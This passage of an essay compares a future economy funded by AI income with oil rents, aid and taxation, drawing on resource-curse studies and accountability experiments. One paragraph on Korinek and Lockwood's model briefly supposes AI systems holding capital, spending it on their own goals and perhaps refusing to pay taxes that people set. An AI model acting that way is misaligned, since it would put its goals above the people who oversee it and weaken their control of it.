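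The model also predicts less harm in richer countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds an oil field and exports $10 billion of oil a year from it. The country would lose 0.93 points if its income per head had been $800, but only 0.16 points if it had been $8,000. The difference is largely due to oil's share of the economy, which after the discovery would be more than a third in the poorer country and about 6% in the richer one. The model would therefore predict a smaller effect in the richer country even if wealth gave no protection. This limits how far the result can reassure today's rich democracies, because a rich country that got most of its income from AI would be closer to the poorer country's position.

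A country's long history of bad government could still explain an apparent effect of oil. Statisticians address this with "fixed effects", which compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross acknowledged in a footnote that when he did this, oil lost statistical significance, as did almost everything else in the model.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data from 1800 to 2006 to compare each country with itself over time, and found no sign that oil or minerals made countries less democratic. They also looked individually at 53 countries that relied on natural resources, and concluded that in 45 of them resources had either helped democracy or made no difference.

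### Why the harm appears only after the 1970s

Andersen and Ross (2014) argue in *The Big Oil Change* that both findings can be right. They reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis, again comparing each country with itself over time, but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980. They found no strong evidence of harm before then, but found that afterwards oil made authoritarian countries much less likely to become democracies.

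Part of the explanation is that countries produced very little oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced $100 of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did so in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. More importantly, seven large international companies controlled the oil trade until the 1970s and kept most of the rent from oil outside the West. Governments there then took most of the rent by seizing the companies' assets or forcing them to accept worse terms.

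Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Raising the threshold for a significant oil producer to $500 per person makes the difference fivefold.

Andersen and Ross also criticise the way Haber and Menaldo judged individual countries. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period, so the oil states' gains do not show that oil was harmless.

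The reply is persuasive, but its evidence comes from about three decades when democracy was spreading quickly across much of the world. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest the curse may exist only in particular periods or places. They note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource revenues helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

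The timing of oil's harm to democracy is more relevant to AI than the average size of that harm. Oil did little visible harm while foreign companies kept the profits, but considerable harm once governments received them. This supports the theory that oil damages democracy by giving governments money they did not need to raise from their citizens. It also makes public ownership of AI look riskier than if the harm came from natural resources themselves.

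However, the finding is about authoritarian governments that stayed in power. It does not show whether a windfall can turn an established democracy into an autocracy, the question that matters most for the countries where the leading AI companies are based.

### Whether an established democracy is safe

Masi and Ricciuti found that oil discoveries did not make fairly democratic countries less democratic, which is the most direct evidence on whether democracies can withstand a windfall. But those democracies, like Norway, still depended on their people's work and taxes, so the finding does not show that a democracy could cope with losing nearly all its old sources of revenue.

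Ariel Paz-Sawicki and Lior Herman doubt that even rich democracies are immune. Their example is Israel, where companies found large offshore gas fields in 2009 and 2010. According to Paz-Sawicki's *Can Fossil-Fuel Wealth Weaken Even Strong Democracies?* (2026), the public won the first big dispute. The gas industry fought a proposed windfall tax, and the Obama administration intervened on behalf of a Texan company that part-owned the fields, but Israel raised taxes in 2011 and doubled the public's share of the profits.

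The industry won a later dispute over competition. In 2015 the competition commissioner, David Gilo, wanted to break up the monopoly that was charging power stations high prices. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu intervened, and the government adopted a plan that left the monopoly with 90% of the gas. Several regulators who opposed the plan lost their posts.

Paz-Sawicki and Herman interviewed 22 senior officials, regulators and industry figures, and searched public records to learn how the industry had gained so much influence. They identified 32 former public officials who later worked for it, including three competition commissioners and three oil and gas commissioners. The owners of the gas fields also held stakes in, or did business with, the country's two leading television channels and several newspaper groups. The industry directed its advertising towards media that supported it.

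In 2023 the V-Dem Institute, which rates political systems, stopped classing Israel as a liberal democracy. Israel's democracy was already under strain from the occupation of the Palestinian territories, ultra-nationalism and powerful religious institutions. The researchers suggest that gas may have made these existing trends worse, but they do not claim that it caused the downgrade, and one country's experience is not enough to show whether gas wealth weakens democracy.

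Israel's government still relied on ordinary taxes, so the case does not fit the usual rentier story. But the companies had the money to hire its officials and court its press. An AI company could do the same while everyone still had a job. Before the 1970s, foreign oil companies may have done less damage of this kind in the countries where they produced oil because so much of their profit went abroad. Leaving AI rents in private hands would therefore not necessarily be safer than giving them to the state.

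### Do people ignore money they did not pay in?

Comparisons between countries cannot show why oil weakens accountability. The traditional explanation is that people closely watch how the government spends their taxes but care less about money from elsewhere. *On Revenues and Accountability* (de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, 2018) tested this explanation with broadly representative national samples of 3,653 people in Ghana and 3,186 in Uganda.

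Interviewers told everyone that a large sum, at least 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana or 5 trillion shillings in Uganda, would become available over the next few years. They varied only the source and the recipient. By random assignment, each person heard one of four descriptions of the money:

- taxes that all citizens would pay on wages and purchases
- sales of the country's recently discovered oil
- foreign aid to the government
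- foreign aid to non-governmental organisations (NGOs), bypassing the government

People could then sign a petition, anonymously or under their own name, calling for an independent agency to track the money. They could also text their member of parliament or donate to groups that monitor the government. Donations came out of the small payment people received for taking part, 6 cedis or 1,000 shillings, so giving had a real cost.

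Many people were willing to act. About 62% of Ghanaians and 59% of Ugandans signed the petition, most of them under their own names. In Ghana 48% donated, and in Uganda 57.5% did. On average, people gave away more than a third of what they had received.

The source of the money made no meaningful difference as long as the government received it. People told about taxes were no keener to monitor the spending than people told about oil or aid, and they didn't expect officials to steal less of the money or spend more of it on public services. The same was true of better-off taxpayers, opposition supporters and people who thought the government very corrupt. The 500 current and former members of parliament the researchers interviewed also saw little difference between the three kinds of revenue.

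In Uganda, it did matter who would handle the money. Ugandans thought NGOs less likely than the government to misuse it, and were more willing to take action over NGO money, though de la Cuesta and colleagues had expected people to monitor it less. One possible reason is that the interviewers had invited people to donate to NGOs, which may have encouraged them to help with the NGOs' work. The difference was weaker in Ghana, where people thought NGO money slightly more likely to benefit the public, but this result was only marginally significant.

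The experiment is strong evidence against the simple claim that people do not care about unearned public money, but weaker evidence about what would happen if taxes disappeared. Participants heard a few sentences about a future budget, but in their daily lives they still earned their own money and paid tax whenever they bought something. The published version, *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019), points out that taxes on purchases are easy to overlook because shops include them in the price. Hearing about taxes may therefore not have made many participants feel any more like taxpayers than hearing about oil did.

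### What happens when people actually hand over the money

Other researchers made the tax harder to overlook by having people pay it. For *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, Martin (2016) recruited 371 people in Kampala, Uganda, and assigned 296 of them to play citizens in a simple game and the rest to play leaders.

In one version, the citizen received a wage of 1,000 shillings and paid half of it in tax. The experimenters doubled this money and gave the leader the 1,000 shillings as a "group fund". In the other version, the citizen received a wage of 500 shillings and paid no tax, while the leader received the same 1,000 shillings as a grant. Either way, the citizen had 500 shillings when the leader decided how much of the fund to share. A citizen who thought the share too small could pay 100 shillings to have 400 taken from the leader. Since the players never met again, citizens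 gained nothing financially by punishing a leader.

Citizens who had paid tax demanded an average of 460 shillings to refrain from punishing the leader, about 13% more than the 408 shillings that untaxed citizens demanded. The difference was about 30% among the groups with the most experience of paying tax in Uganda.

Martin's explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. Suppose people judge their position against their income before tax. A citizen who pays tax T and receives public services worth G is then at

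x = G − T.

A citizen who pays no tax is at x = G, and so treats any services as a gain. In Martin's model, people get some satisfaction from punishing a government, and the satisfaction grows with the wellbeing they lost when it failed to spend the whole budget on services. They punish it if

β × (wellbeing lost) > c,

where β measures how much they care about punishing bad government and c is the cost of doing so.

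Suppose the budget is 100 and the government spends only 60 on services. An untaxed citizen gains 60 instead of 100, which feels like missing out on 40. A citizen who paid 100 in tax is 40 worse off than before the tax. If losses count double, that feels like losing 80. If β is 1 and c is 50, only the taxed citizen would punish the government.

Events in Uganda fit this account. In 2012 investigators found that almost $20 million of aid had disappeared from the prime minister's office, yet the press reported no protests. That year, market traders in the town of Lira complained that the city had stopped collecting rubbish, even though they paid fees to trade there. They dumped buckets of rubbish outside City Hall, and collection soon resumed. But the rubbish had also been rotting beside their stalls and keeping customers away, so the fees were not their only reason to protest.

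Taxation clearly raised citizens' demands in the game, but citizens who had contributed nothing to the fund still demanded two-fifths of it and were willing to pay to punish a leader who gave them less. If people behaved similarly with AI income, governments would face somewhat weaker demands, but the public would still care what they did with the money.

The theory also leaves open what people would count as a loss if they no longer earned wages. Someone who had received the same monthly payment for ten years might treat it as their normal income. A cut would then feel like a loss, and could anger them as much as a tax increase does now.

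### Why information may make up for missing taxes

Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, ran a similar experiment outside the laboratory, in Blora, Indonesia. The district has oil and gas and gets most of its revenue from the central government. In the three months before a local election in 2010, canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults at home. They gave some of them 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and had them pay a simulated tax to the district. The others received 10,000 rupiah and paid nothing. The canvassers also emphasised to the first group how much of the district's revenue came from taxes, and to the second how much came from windfalls.

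The share of people willing to monitor the budget was five percentage points higher in the tax group, and the share who used a postcard to tell the district's leader they were dissatisfied was six points higher. But paying the tax did not make people more likely to take part in politics overall, whether Paler measured this by the number of postcards sent or by survey answers. The effect was modest, and it was weaker for actions that required more effort.

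Paler also gave some people in each group new information about how the district had spent its money. The news was mostly bad, and the share who thought the government was performing worse than they had believed rose by 44 points. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) reports that, once informed, people in the windfall group cared just as much about misused money as people in the tax group, though they had been less inclined to look for the information. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, researchers who reran the analysis in 2022 with Paler's data and code reproduced seven of the eight claims they checked.

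If the main effect of a windfall is that people stop checking the accounts, a practical remedy is for a government or an independent body to publish the accounts and bring them to people's attention. This would be much easier than restoring an economy in which everyone pays substantial taxes. It would fail if the information were too complicated to understand, which is a particular risk if AI systems ran most of the government.

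### How a sense of ownership may reconcile the experiments

Paler found that the tax worked partly by making people feel that the budget belonged to them. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) generalize this explanation in *Owning It*, arguing that people who regard public money as theirs expect more from it and so become angrier when officials waste it. Paying tax can create this sense of ownership, but people may also feel it about oil or aid.

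To test the idea, they ran Martin's game again in Kampala in 2017 with 1,032 citizens, then asked how far people agreed that "the group fund belonged to me". Those who agreed more strongly had demanded more from the leader, whatever the source of the fund.

That result could just mean that assertive people both claim ownership and demand more. The researchers therefore tried to create a sense of ownership by telling some citizens that half of an oil-funded pot was "the share of the oil money that belongs to you, as the citizen". These citizens never held the money, and the leader was free to keep it, but the statement raised their demands by about 44 shillings on a fund of 1,000. A similar statement about aid raised demands by about 40 shillings, and paying a tax raised them by about 42.

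Telling citizens that oil money belonged to all Ugandans had no such effect. People seem to have needed to hear that a particular amount was theirs.

A sense of ownership does not fully explain these results. The statement about oil did not measurably increase it, perhaps because the researchers used a cruder scale for that question. In the tax and aid games, ownership accounted for only about half of the increase in demands. But the researchers also surveyed 2,514 Ugandans across 11 districts, and again found that strengthening people's sense of ownership led them to put more pressure on their leaders.

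Ownership could explain why the earlier surveys in Ghana and Uganda found no difference between taxes, oil and aid. If people already felt that all three belonged to them, a sentence telling them where the money came from would have changed little. In Martin's and Paler's experiments, people had money in hand and then gave some of it up, which probably made the tax feel more like their own money. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys were not designed to test it.

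A government could give each citizen a named share of the AI industry, with a statement of what it had earned and where the money had gone. The evidence suggests that people would defend such a share more vigorously than they would defend a fund that belonged to the nation. Rulers can also encourage people to see public wealth as the ruler's own. President Yoweri Museveni has called Uganda's reserves "my oil", and the head of an AI-funded government could speak of the public's income as a personal gift.

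### What the experiments take for granted

All of these experiments measure whether people want to hold leaders to account, not whether leaders have to respond. In the games, a citizen could pay 100 shillings to guarantee that the leader lost 400. Real citizens have such power only if they can vote a leader out, go on strike or cause trouble in some other way.

This limits the experiments' value as a reply to Drago and Laine, who mainly argue that governments would lose their reasons to listen. People could remain as angry about wasted money as they are today, and an AI-funded government could ignore them more safely. The experiments are some evidence against a different claim, that comfortable people who pay no tax would stop making demands.

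The experiments also paid sums that were small compared with people's earnings. An average citizen in the 2017 games received about three times the median daily wage, which is too little to give up work for. Nobody in the experiments relied on the government for most of their income. Someone who did might feel a stronger sense of ownership, or might be too afraid of losing the money to complain.

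### Whether people work less

Critics of aid have long compared it to welfare payments that discourage people from working. In *Aid 'dependency'*, Collier concluded that any effect of aid on a nation's work effort was negligible. He thought aid might even encourage work, because a government that receives it can cut taxes that distort people's decisions.

This is plausible because the payments are small. In a country with an income of $500 per person, aid worth a tenth of the economy comes to $50 per person a year. Governments and donors spend much of it on things like clinics and roads, so a farmer receives little or no cash and still has to grow food. If the government also cuts taxes, the farmer keeps more of any extra income and has more reason to earn it.

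A tax cut can therefore encourage people to work while weakening accountability. Bräutigam observes that aid-dependent governments put less effort into collecting taxes. This is a concern if taxpayers keep governments honest, but lower taxes may also lead people to work more.

Cash paid directly to individuals is a closer parallel to an AI dividend. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, typically $1,000 to $2,000 in recent decades. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with a weighted average of other states where employment had followed a similar path before the payments began. They found no fall in the share of Alaskans with jobs, although the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Some people may have worked less, but residents also spent their dividends locally, which probably created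 jobs for others.

Neither result shows what would happen if the payment were large enough to live on. A couple with two children might receive $6,000 a year from Alaska's fund, which is too little for either parent to stop working, whereas $60,000 a year might make that possible.

The explanation for Alaska's steady employment would also not apply in a fully automated economy. When Alaskans spend their dividends at a restaurant, the owner may hire another waiter. If machines cooked and served the food, the owner would buy another machine instead, and no new job would offset the work people gave up.

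Employment would become a poor measure of effort once AI did nearly all paid work, because it would collapse whether or not people had grown idle. Researchers would have to look instead at how people spent their time, for example whether they still learned difficult skills, raised children attentively or finished unpaid projects they had started.

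## What changes when the income does not run out and no foreigner pays it

Oil wells eventually run dry and foreigners buy most of the oil, whereas AI income might last indefinitely and the world as a whole has no foreigners to sell to. Some explanations of the resource curse depend on the income being finite or foreign, but so do some of an oil state's reasons for planning ahead.

### Why a finite income gives a government reason to save

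Suppose a country's oil brings in $5 billion a year for 20 years, and savings earn 3% interest. A payment due in ten years is worth less than the same payment now, because money in hand can earn interest in the meantime. In billions, the 20 payments together are worth

5 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) / 0.03 ≈ 74.

A fund of $74 billion earning 3% pays about $2.2 billion a year forever. A prudent government would therefore spend $2.2 billion of its $5 billion in annual oil money and save the other $2.8 billion. When the oil ran out, its fund would hold about $74 billion and could keep paying the same amount. A government that had spent everything would lose all $5 billion a year at once.

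The longer the oil lasts, the less of the income the government has to save. At 3% interest, the share is 1.03⁻ᵀ, where T is the number of years left. That comes to 55% with 20 years left, 23% with 50 and 5% with 100. If the income lasted forever, the government would not need to save for this reason, and if it also grew, the government could even justify borrowing. If the $5 billion grew by 1% a year forever, it would be worth $250 billion today, enough to support spending of $7.5 billion a year from the start.

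These calculations require governments to guess future prices, costs, reserves and interest rates, as Eyraud, Gbohoui and Medas (2023) point out in *A New Fiscal Framework for Resource-Rich Countries*, and oil may become obsolete before it runs out. A government that borrowed against decades of expected AI growth would be making a much riskier guess.

Saving also differs from diversifying, which means building up other industries. A fund needs hardly any workers, but new industries usually need many, so only diversifying gives a government a financial reason to educate its people. If the government in the example saved perfectly, after 20 years it would have a permanent income that required nobody in the country to work. Norway's oil fund already provides some income of this kind. Oil running out therefore does less to make rulers depend on their people than it first seems.

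### Whether a lasting income would be better or worse

Drago and Laine see the permanence of AI wealth as a drawback because it removes the motive to diversify. But many oil states have had that motive and not acted on it. Between 2001 and 2008, as oil prices rose, government spending in oil-producing countries more than doubled. Eyraud and colleagues report that the average deficit, excluding oil revenue and interest payments, grew from about 15% to about 25% of the non-oil economy.

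The more hopeful view is that a lasting income would spare people the damage done by booms and busts. The price of oil fell by about 40% to near $60 a barrel in 2009, then rose above $100 in the following years. Some governments get more than 80% of their revenue from commodities. When prices fall, these governments need to borrow, but lenders charge them more, which can force them to cut spending suddenly. After the boom and bust of the late 1970s, some resource-rich countries were no richer per person in the late 1990s than in 1970.

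However, a permanent income need not be steady. Oil prices swing mainly because global supply and demand change, which has little to do with any one country's wells running dry. AI prices can swing too. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A government that taxed the owners of those chips would have had to manage a revenue boom.

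A lasting income might also end the scramble for a shrinking stock. When several factions can draw on the same oil money, each has a reason to take what it can before the others do. Economists call this "voracity", and Eyraud and colleagues list it, along with corruption and civil conflict, as a way resource rents can hold back growth. A faction would lose less by waiting if the same income arrived again the next year.

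But control of a permanent income is worth more. At 3% interest, $5 billion a year forever is worth about $167 billion, more than twice the value of the 20-year oil income. A permanent income could therefore calm disputes over each year's budget while giving people more reason to seize power and keep it.

### What it costs to keep AI income coming

AI produces income without using up a fixed stock, but that income would soon stop if nobody replaced the equipment. A data centre whose computers draw one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, so that cost depends heavily on how long the chips last.

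Epoch AI estimates that such a centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Those figures include electricity and a normal return for investors, so anything the centre earns beyond them is rent. A centre that took in $10 billion a year would fall $3 billion short with three-year equipment but earn $3 billion of rent with seven-year equipment. In either case, it would also have to pay to develop the models it ran.

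People in the industry disagree about how long AI chips stay useful. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than company accounts assume, because heat and electrical stress damage them and newer chips do the same work several times faster. Fortune (2026) compares buying chips to restocking a supermarket, but also reports that Amazon's Andy Jassy puts their useful life at five to six years.

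The rise in H100 rents supports Jassy, since customers were paying more for a chip that had been on the market for over three years. But this was during a shortage, and old chips could lose their value quickly once supply caught up. Lenders seem willing to plan on about five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for chips that the AI company Anthropic will lease for five years. The lease payments will go to repaying the investors.

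Companies are investing far more than they need to replace old equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested more than $210 billion in capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Epoch AI finds that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year, and their cash from operations by about 23%. The companies remain profitable on paper because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over its expected life.

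Most of this money pays for expansion, so it doesn't show what a mature AI economy would have to spend on upkeep. If chips lasted five years and the number in use stayed the same, owners would have to replace a fifth of them each year. As long as developers keep competing, owners may be forced to replace chips sooner.

AI also needs energy and land. Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50% more, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes grid connection delays and shortages of transformers and memory chips. Enlit World reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, though that figure includes wind and solar farms as well as data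 centres.

These shortages may ease, but good sites with a large power connection are likely to remain valuable. Land also does not wear out, so its owners could keep collecting rent without the constant reinvestment that chips require.

Heavy upkeep would restore part of the reason to save, because a government or company that spent all its AI income would soon lose the means to earn more. It would not necessarily restore the reason to educate people. Today people build the chip factories and power lines, so their skills are valuable to anyone who wants AI income to continue. In a fully automated economy, machines would do that work, so even expensive upkeep would not make the owners depend on human workers.

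### Whether machines could take the place of foreign customers

Even if the income lasts, it matters who pays it. On an island where 100 farmers each grow ten sacks of grain and give three to a landlord, the landlord can live well on the 300 sacks, but only while the farmers keep working. If the island had oil to sell abroad instead, it could import all its grain and the farmers could stop.

Beblawi insisted that the rent come from abroad because landlords who collect rent at home need a productive class to pay it. But selling a gift of nature to foreigners was not enough. He excluded a country that lived on foreign tourists visiting its beaches if most of its people worked looking after them.

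A country could earn external rent by selling AI services abroad, which might widen income gaps between countries. But other countries would be paying that rent, so for the world as a whole, all AI income is internal. By Beblawi's reasoning, a world that lived on AI income would need a vigorous productive sector and could not be a rentier economy.

That conclusion assumes that people make up the productive sector, as they did when Beblawi wrote in 1987. AI systems and robots could replace them. The income would then be external to human work but not to the country, though this is an inference from Beblawi's definition that he did not draw himself. On the island, machines would grow the 1,000 sacks, and the landlord would no longer need the farmers.

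The inference is plausible because oil states have always depended on productive workers, most of them abroad. Factory workers in Japan or Europe helped produce what Kuwait received in exchange for its oil, and Kuwait's rulers did not have to tax them or win their votes. If machines did the producing, a government could likewise neglect its own people without losing the production it depended on.

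An oil state relies on foreigners to buy its oil and to sell it food and machinery, and they can refuse. A country whose machines made nearly everything its people used would be less exposed to embargoes and foreign recessions, but outsiders would also have less influence over how its government behaved.

The second difference is that the public might own the machines. If every islander had an equal share, the income would reach people who had not worked for it, but no separate owner would collect it. The government would need the islanders' consent to tax their shares, or would at least have to take the shares by force. Kuwaitis have no such claim on an oil field that belongs to the state. Whether the government could ignore the islanders would depend on how secure their property rights were.

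Any change would also be gradual, with no clear point at which human work stopped mattering. As long as people do work that machines cannot, such as repairing power lines or running some factories, the income partly depends on them and they can bargain over it.

### Why Dutch disease needs trading partners

Foreign buyers are essential to Dutch disease, in which resource exports hurt a country's other exporters. Suppose a factory spends 36 pesos to make a shirt and sells it abroad for $10. At 4 pesos to the dollar, it receives 40 pesos and makes a profit of 4. Then oil exports bring so many dollars into the country that a dollar is worth only 3 pesos. The factory now receives 30 pesos for the same shirt and loses 6, while a $10 imported shirt becomes a quarter cheaper in local shops.

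Oil can hurt the shirt factory even if the exchange rate is fixed. Eyraud and colleagues explain that higher resource prices raise wages and profits in the resource industry, and people spend some of the extra money on things that must be produced locally, such as haircuts and building work. This pushes up costs throughout the country. Builders can charge their customers more, but the factory cannot, because its customers can buy from other countries.

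A world economy that ran on AI would have no outside currency to trade against and no outside suppliers to lose business to. If shirts became more expensive to make, their price could rise and people would still have to buy them from someone on Earth. The AI industry could still hurt other industries by outbidding them for electricity, land or equipment.

Individual countries can still be affected, particularly while only a few sell what the AI industry needs. The Lowy Institute says that Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's AI servers and that the boom has widened the gap between the island's technology companies and the rest of its economy. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Taiwanese makers of machinery, metals and chemicals suffered from a strong currency in 2025, while exports of AI hardware rose sharply. But those firms also faced 20% American tariffs from which chips were exempt,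 so the currency may have caused only part of their trouble.

The Economist makes nearly the opposite complaint. According to a Taipei Times (2025) editorial, the magazine thinks Taiwan has avoided Dutch disease by holding its currency down, which has weakened purchasing power and raised house prices. The editorial rejects the comparison because Taiwan's chip industry relies heavily on imports. Buying foreign equipment and materials sends abroad some of the money that would otherwise push the currency up.

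Taiwan's central bank also rejects the diagnosis. It points out that many older manufacturers have joined the AI supply chain, as Focus Taiwan reports. Nan Ya Plastics, for example, makes more glass fibre cloth for AI equipment, and its exports rose 13% in the first five months of 2026. Oil rarely creates so many openings for other manufacturers, so Taiwan may escape the worst effects even if its currency stays strong.

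Dutch disease is also most harmful when the income is temporary. A country that loses its shirt factories during a 20-year oil boom may no longer have the skills or machinery to restart them when the oil is gone. If the income never stopped, the country could keep importing shirts. AI income could therefore do less economic damage, although shirtmakers who lost their jobs would still have lost their bargaining power.

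### What governments could still tax

Even without foreign buyers, a government might stop needing its people's work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask which taxes would still raise money as this happened. They distinguish two possible stages. In the first, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of the economy's output. In the second, AI systems use a growing share of that output for their own purposes.

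| Tax | Today | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| On income from work | Main | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| On consumption | Supporting | Main | Irrelevant |
| On income from capital | Supporting | Supporting | Main |

Taxes on work become less useful because there is less income from work to tax. In their model, the most that such a tax can raise, as a share of everything the economy produces, is

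(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, and ε measures how much people cut back their work when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5, the limit is half of output when owners receive a third of income, but less than a tenth of output when they receive 90%.

All American taxes raise about a quarter of the country's output. With the same ε, a tax on work could no longer raise that much of output once workers' share of income fell below about 29%. The government might still collect more dollars than it does today if the economy had grown enough, but it would have a strong reason to look for other revenue.

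The obvious replacement is a tax on consumption. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its present taxes. Suppose the government paid everyone $40,000 a year and charged that rate on purchases. Someone who lived entirely on the payment and spent all of it would return nearly $11,000 in tax. The net revenue would therefore come from the owners of capital, and the government would need their cooperation more.

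*Position* proposes a version of this tax for AI services, charged as a percentage on the tokens of text that AI systems produce for final users. The country where people used the service would collect the tax, even if a foreign company ran the model. This could help countries that pay AI rent to foreigners, although their own residents might bear some of the cost through higher prices.

Korinek and Lockwood also see a growing case for taxing things that nobody can make more of, such as unimproved land, radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites. A tax on the rent from land does not reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on the normal profit from building data centres may lead companies to build fewer. This advice is economically sound but politically awkward, because a government that relied mainly on such taxes would look much more like a rentier state.

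In the second stage, taxing human consumption would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore ask how much AI capital people should take for their own use each year and how much they should leave to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax on this capital is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to wellbeing next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, a typical value, the tax is 4%.

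Suppose AI systems own capital worth 1,000. After a year of replacing worn-out equipment and spending what they want on their own goals, they have 1,200. A 4% tax would take 48 for people and leave 1,152, so the same tax would raise more the next year. People who cared more about spreading consumption evenly over time might choose 11%, since fast growth would make later generations much richer anyway.

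If the tax took more than a sixth of the 1,200, less than the original 1,000 would remain and the capital would shrink every year. So an AI income can run out if a government takes too much of it. The model assumes that AI systems with goals of their own would keep paying whatever rate people set, which is far from certain. Even if they did, the government would have no new financial reason to invest in people, though it would have a reason to protect the AI systems' capital.

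## What an outside donor's interests do to aid, and who would hold that place with AI

A government that sells oil gets paid whatever it does with the money. Aid donors have views on how recipients should spend the money, and they often want something for themselves, such as an ally's loyalty. Both kinds of income let a government spend without taxing, so comparing their effects is a rough way to find out what difference the donor makes.

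### Why aid seems to have done more good than oil

Collier (2005), in *Is Aid Oil?*, compared aid with oil revenue while rich countries were considering a large increase in aid to Africa. Rising oil prices had already given several African governments a huge sum with no terms attached, and Collier treated this as a "natural experiment" in what a large expansion of aid might do. In 2004, the non-oil sectors of the exporters' economies grew at the same rate as other African countries, when they should have grown faster if money alone were enough.

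One year may be too soon to see a benefit, but Collier and Anke Hoeffler had also measured resource rents around the world since 1970, and found that they made little difference to growth at first and significantly reduced it after about four years. By contrast, another team had found that economic aid substantially raised growth in Africa. When Collier added aid to the model of resource rents, he could firmly reject the hypothesis that aid and rents had the same effect.

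Donors may have chosen better-run countries, but Collier thought this could not fully explain why aid and rents had different effects, because the effects differed even within the same country. He concluded that donors' much-criticised ways of delivering aid must add a good deal of value. He compared aid agencies to hospitals, which spread disease among their patients but still do far more good than harm if well run.

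His explanation starts with tax. African oil governments spent no more than their neighbours, relative to their economies, but they taxed less. With fewer taxpayers watching, politicians could buy the support of local leaders instead of providing services. Suppose it costs $300 million to win an election this way. A government with $400 million in unchecked money can afford it, while one with only $200 million has to win votes by other means, such as building roads. With aid, donors do some of the checking that taxpayers would have done.

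Donors make firms compete for contracts on the projects they fund. Nigeria, which had plenty of oil money and little need of donors, stopped requiring competitive bids for its own projects. When it started again, the projects cost about 40% less. Donors also spend about a quarter of aid on foreign experts, known as technical assistance, so that money never reaches the recipient's treasury. The experts helped governments that had already begun to reform but did not persuade others to start. Debt relief is the form of aid most like oil revenue, because a government whose debts are gone has little reason to keep meeting a donor's terms.

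Donors were less successful when they tried to buy reform. In the 1980s the World Bank lent money in return for promises to change policy, a practice known as conditionality. Some governments got several loans for the same promise, because the Bank's staff were under pressure to lend and so their threats to withhold the next loan were hard to believe. Outside pressure also made governments more hostile to the reforms. The Bank later moved towards rewarding policies that governments had already adopted. Donors seem to have had more influence over how recipients spent a particular sum than over how they ran the country.

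Collier's evidence is about growth, but a country can grow under an unaccountable government. He cites an estimate that aid stops adding to growth once it reaches about 8% of gross domestic product (GDP), although he does not find the evidence for such a limit overwhelming. AI-delivered abundance would be a transfer many times larger than 8% of GDP.

### Why some donors helped dictators stay in power

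*Aid Is Not Oil* (Bermeo 2016) examined the effect on democracy directly. It begins with a model in which a democratic donor wants a favour from a dictator, such as a vote at the United Nations. In return, the donor can give "fungible" aid, which the dictator can spend as he likes or which covers something he would have paid for anyway, freeing up his own money. Or it can fund something the government would never have provided, such as a vaccination programme. The dictator prefers fungible aid, but the donor would rather pay for vaccines because fungible aid may help him hold off democracy.

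Suppose the dictator will do the favour for $2 million of fungible aid or $3 million of vaccines. Let β be the value the donor puts on the political harm done by each dollar of fungible aid. The donor will choose vaccines if

3 < 2(1 + β),

which means if β is more than 0.5.

When the Cold War ended, donors began to care more about democracy (β rose). Most dictators' favours also became less valuable to donors, who dropped the deals that required the most fungible aid. A few dictators remained important, and their favours cost more. Since each extra clinic or vaccine is worth less to a government than the last, donors had to pay a larger share of this higher price in fungible aid.

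Bermeo tested these predictions on 129 developing countries between 1973 and 2010, counting a democratic change when a country gained at least three points in a year on a scale from −10 to 10. Fewer than 5% of the yearly observations met that threshold. Up to 1990, countries that received more aid per person were less likely to make such a gain. From 1993 onwards, Bermeo found no sign of this on average. The pattern was similar when she compared each country with itself over time.

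Unlike aid, oil remained harmful after the Cold War. Countries with more oil income were still less likely to become more democratic, though this result was weaker when Bermeo compared each country only with itself over time.

Aid was still associated with less democratic change in countries of great strategic importance, which Bermeo defined as the five that received the most American military aid each year. Oil's effect did not depend on strategic importance. Untaxed money alone does not easily explain why aid became less harmful in most countries but not in those that donors most needed.

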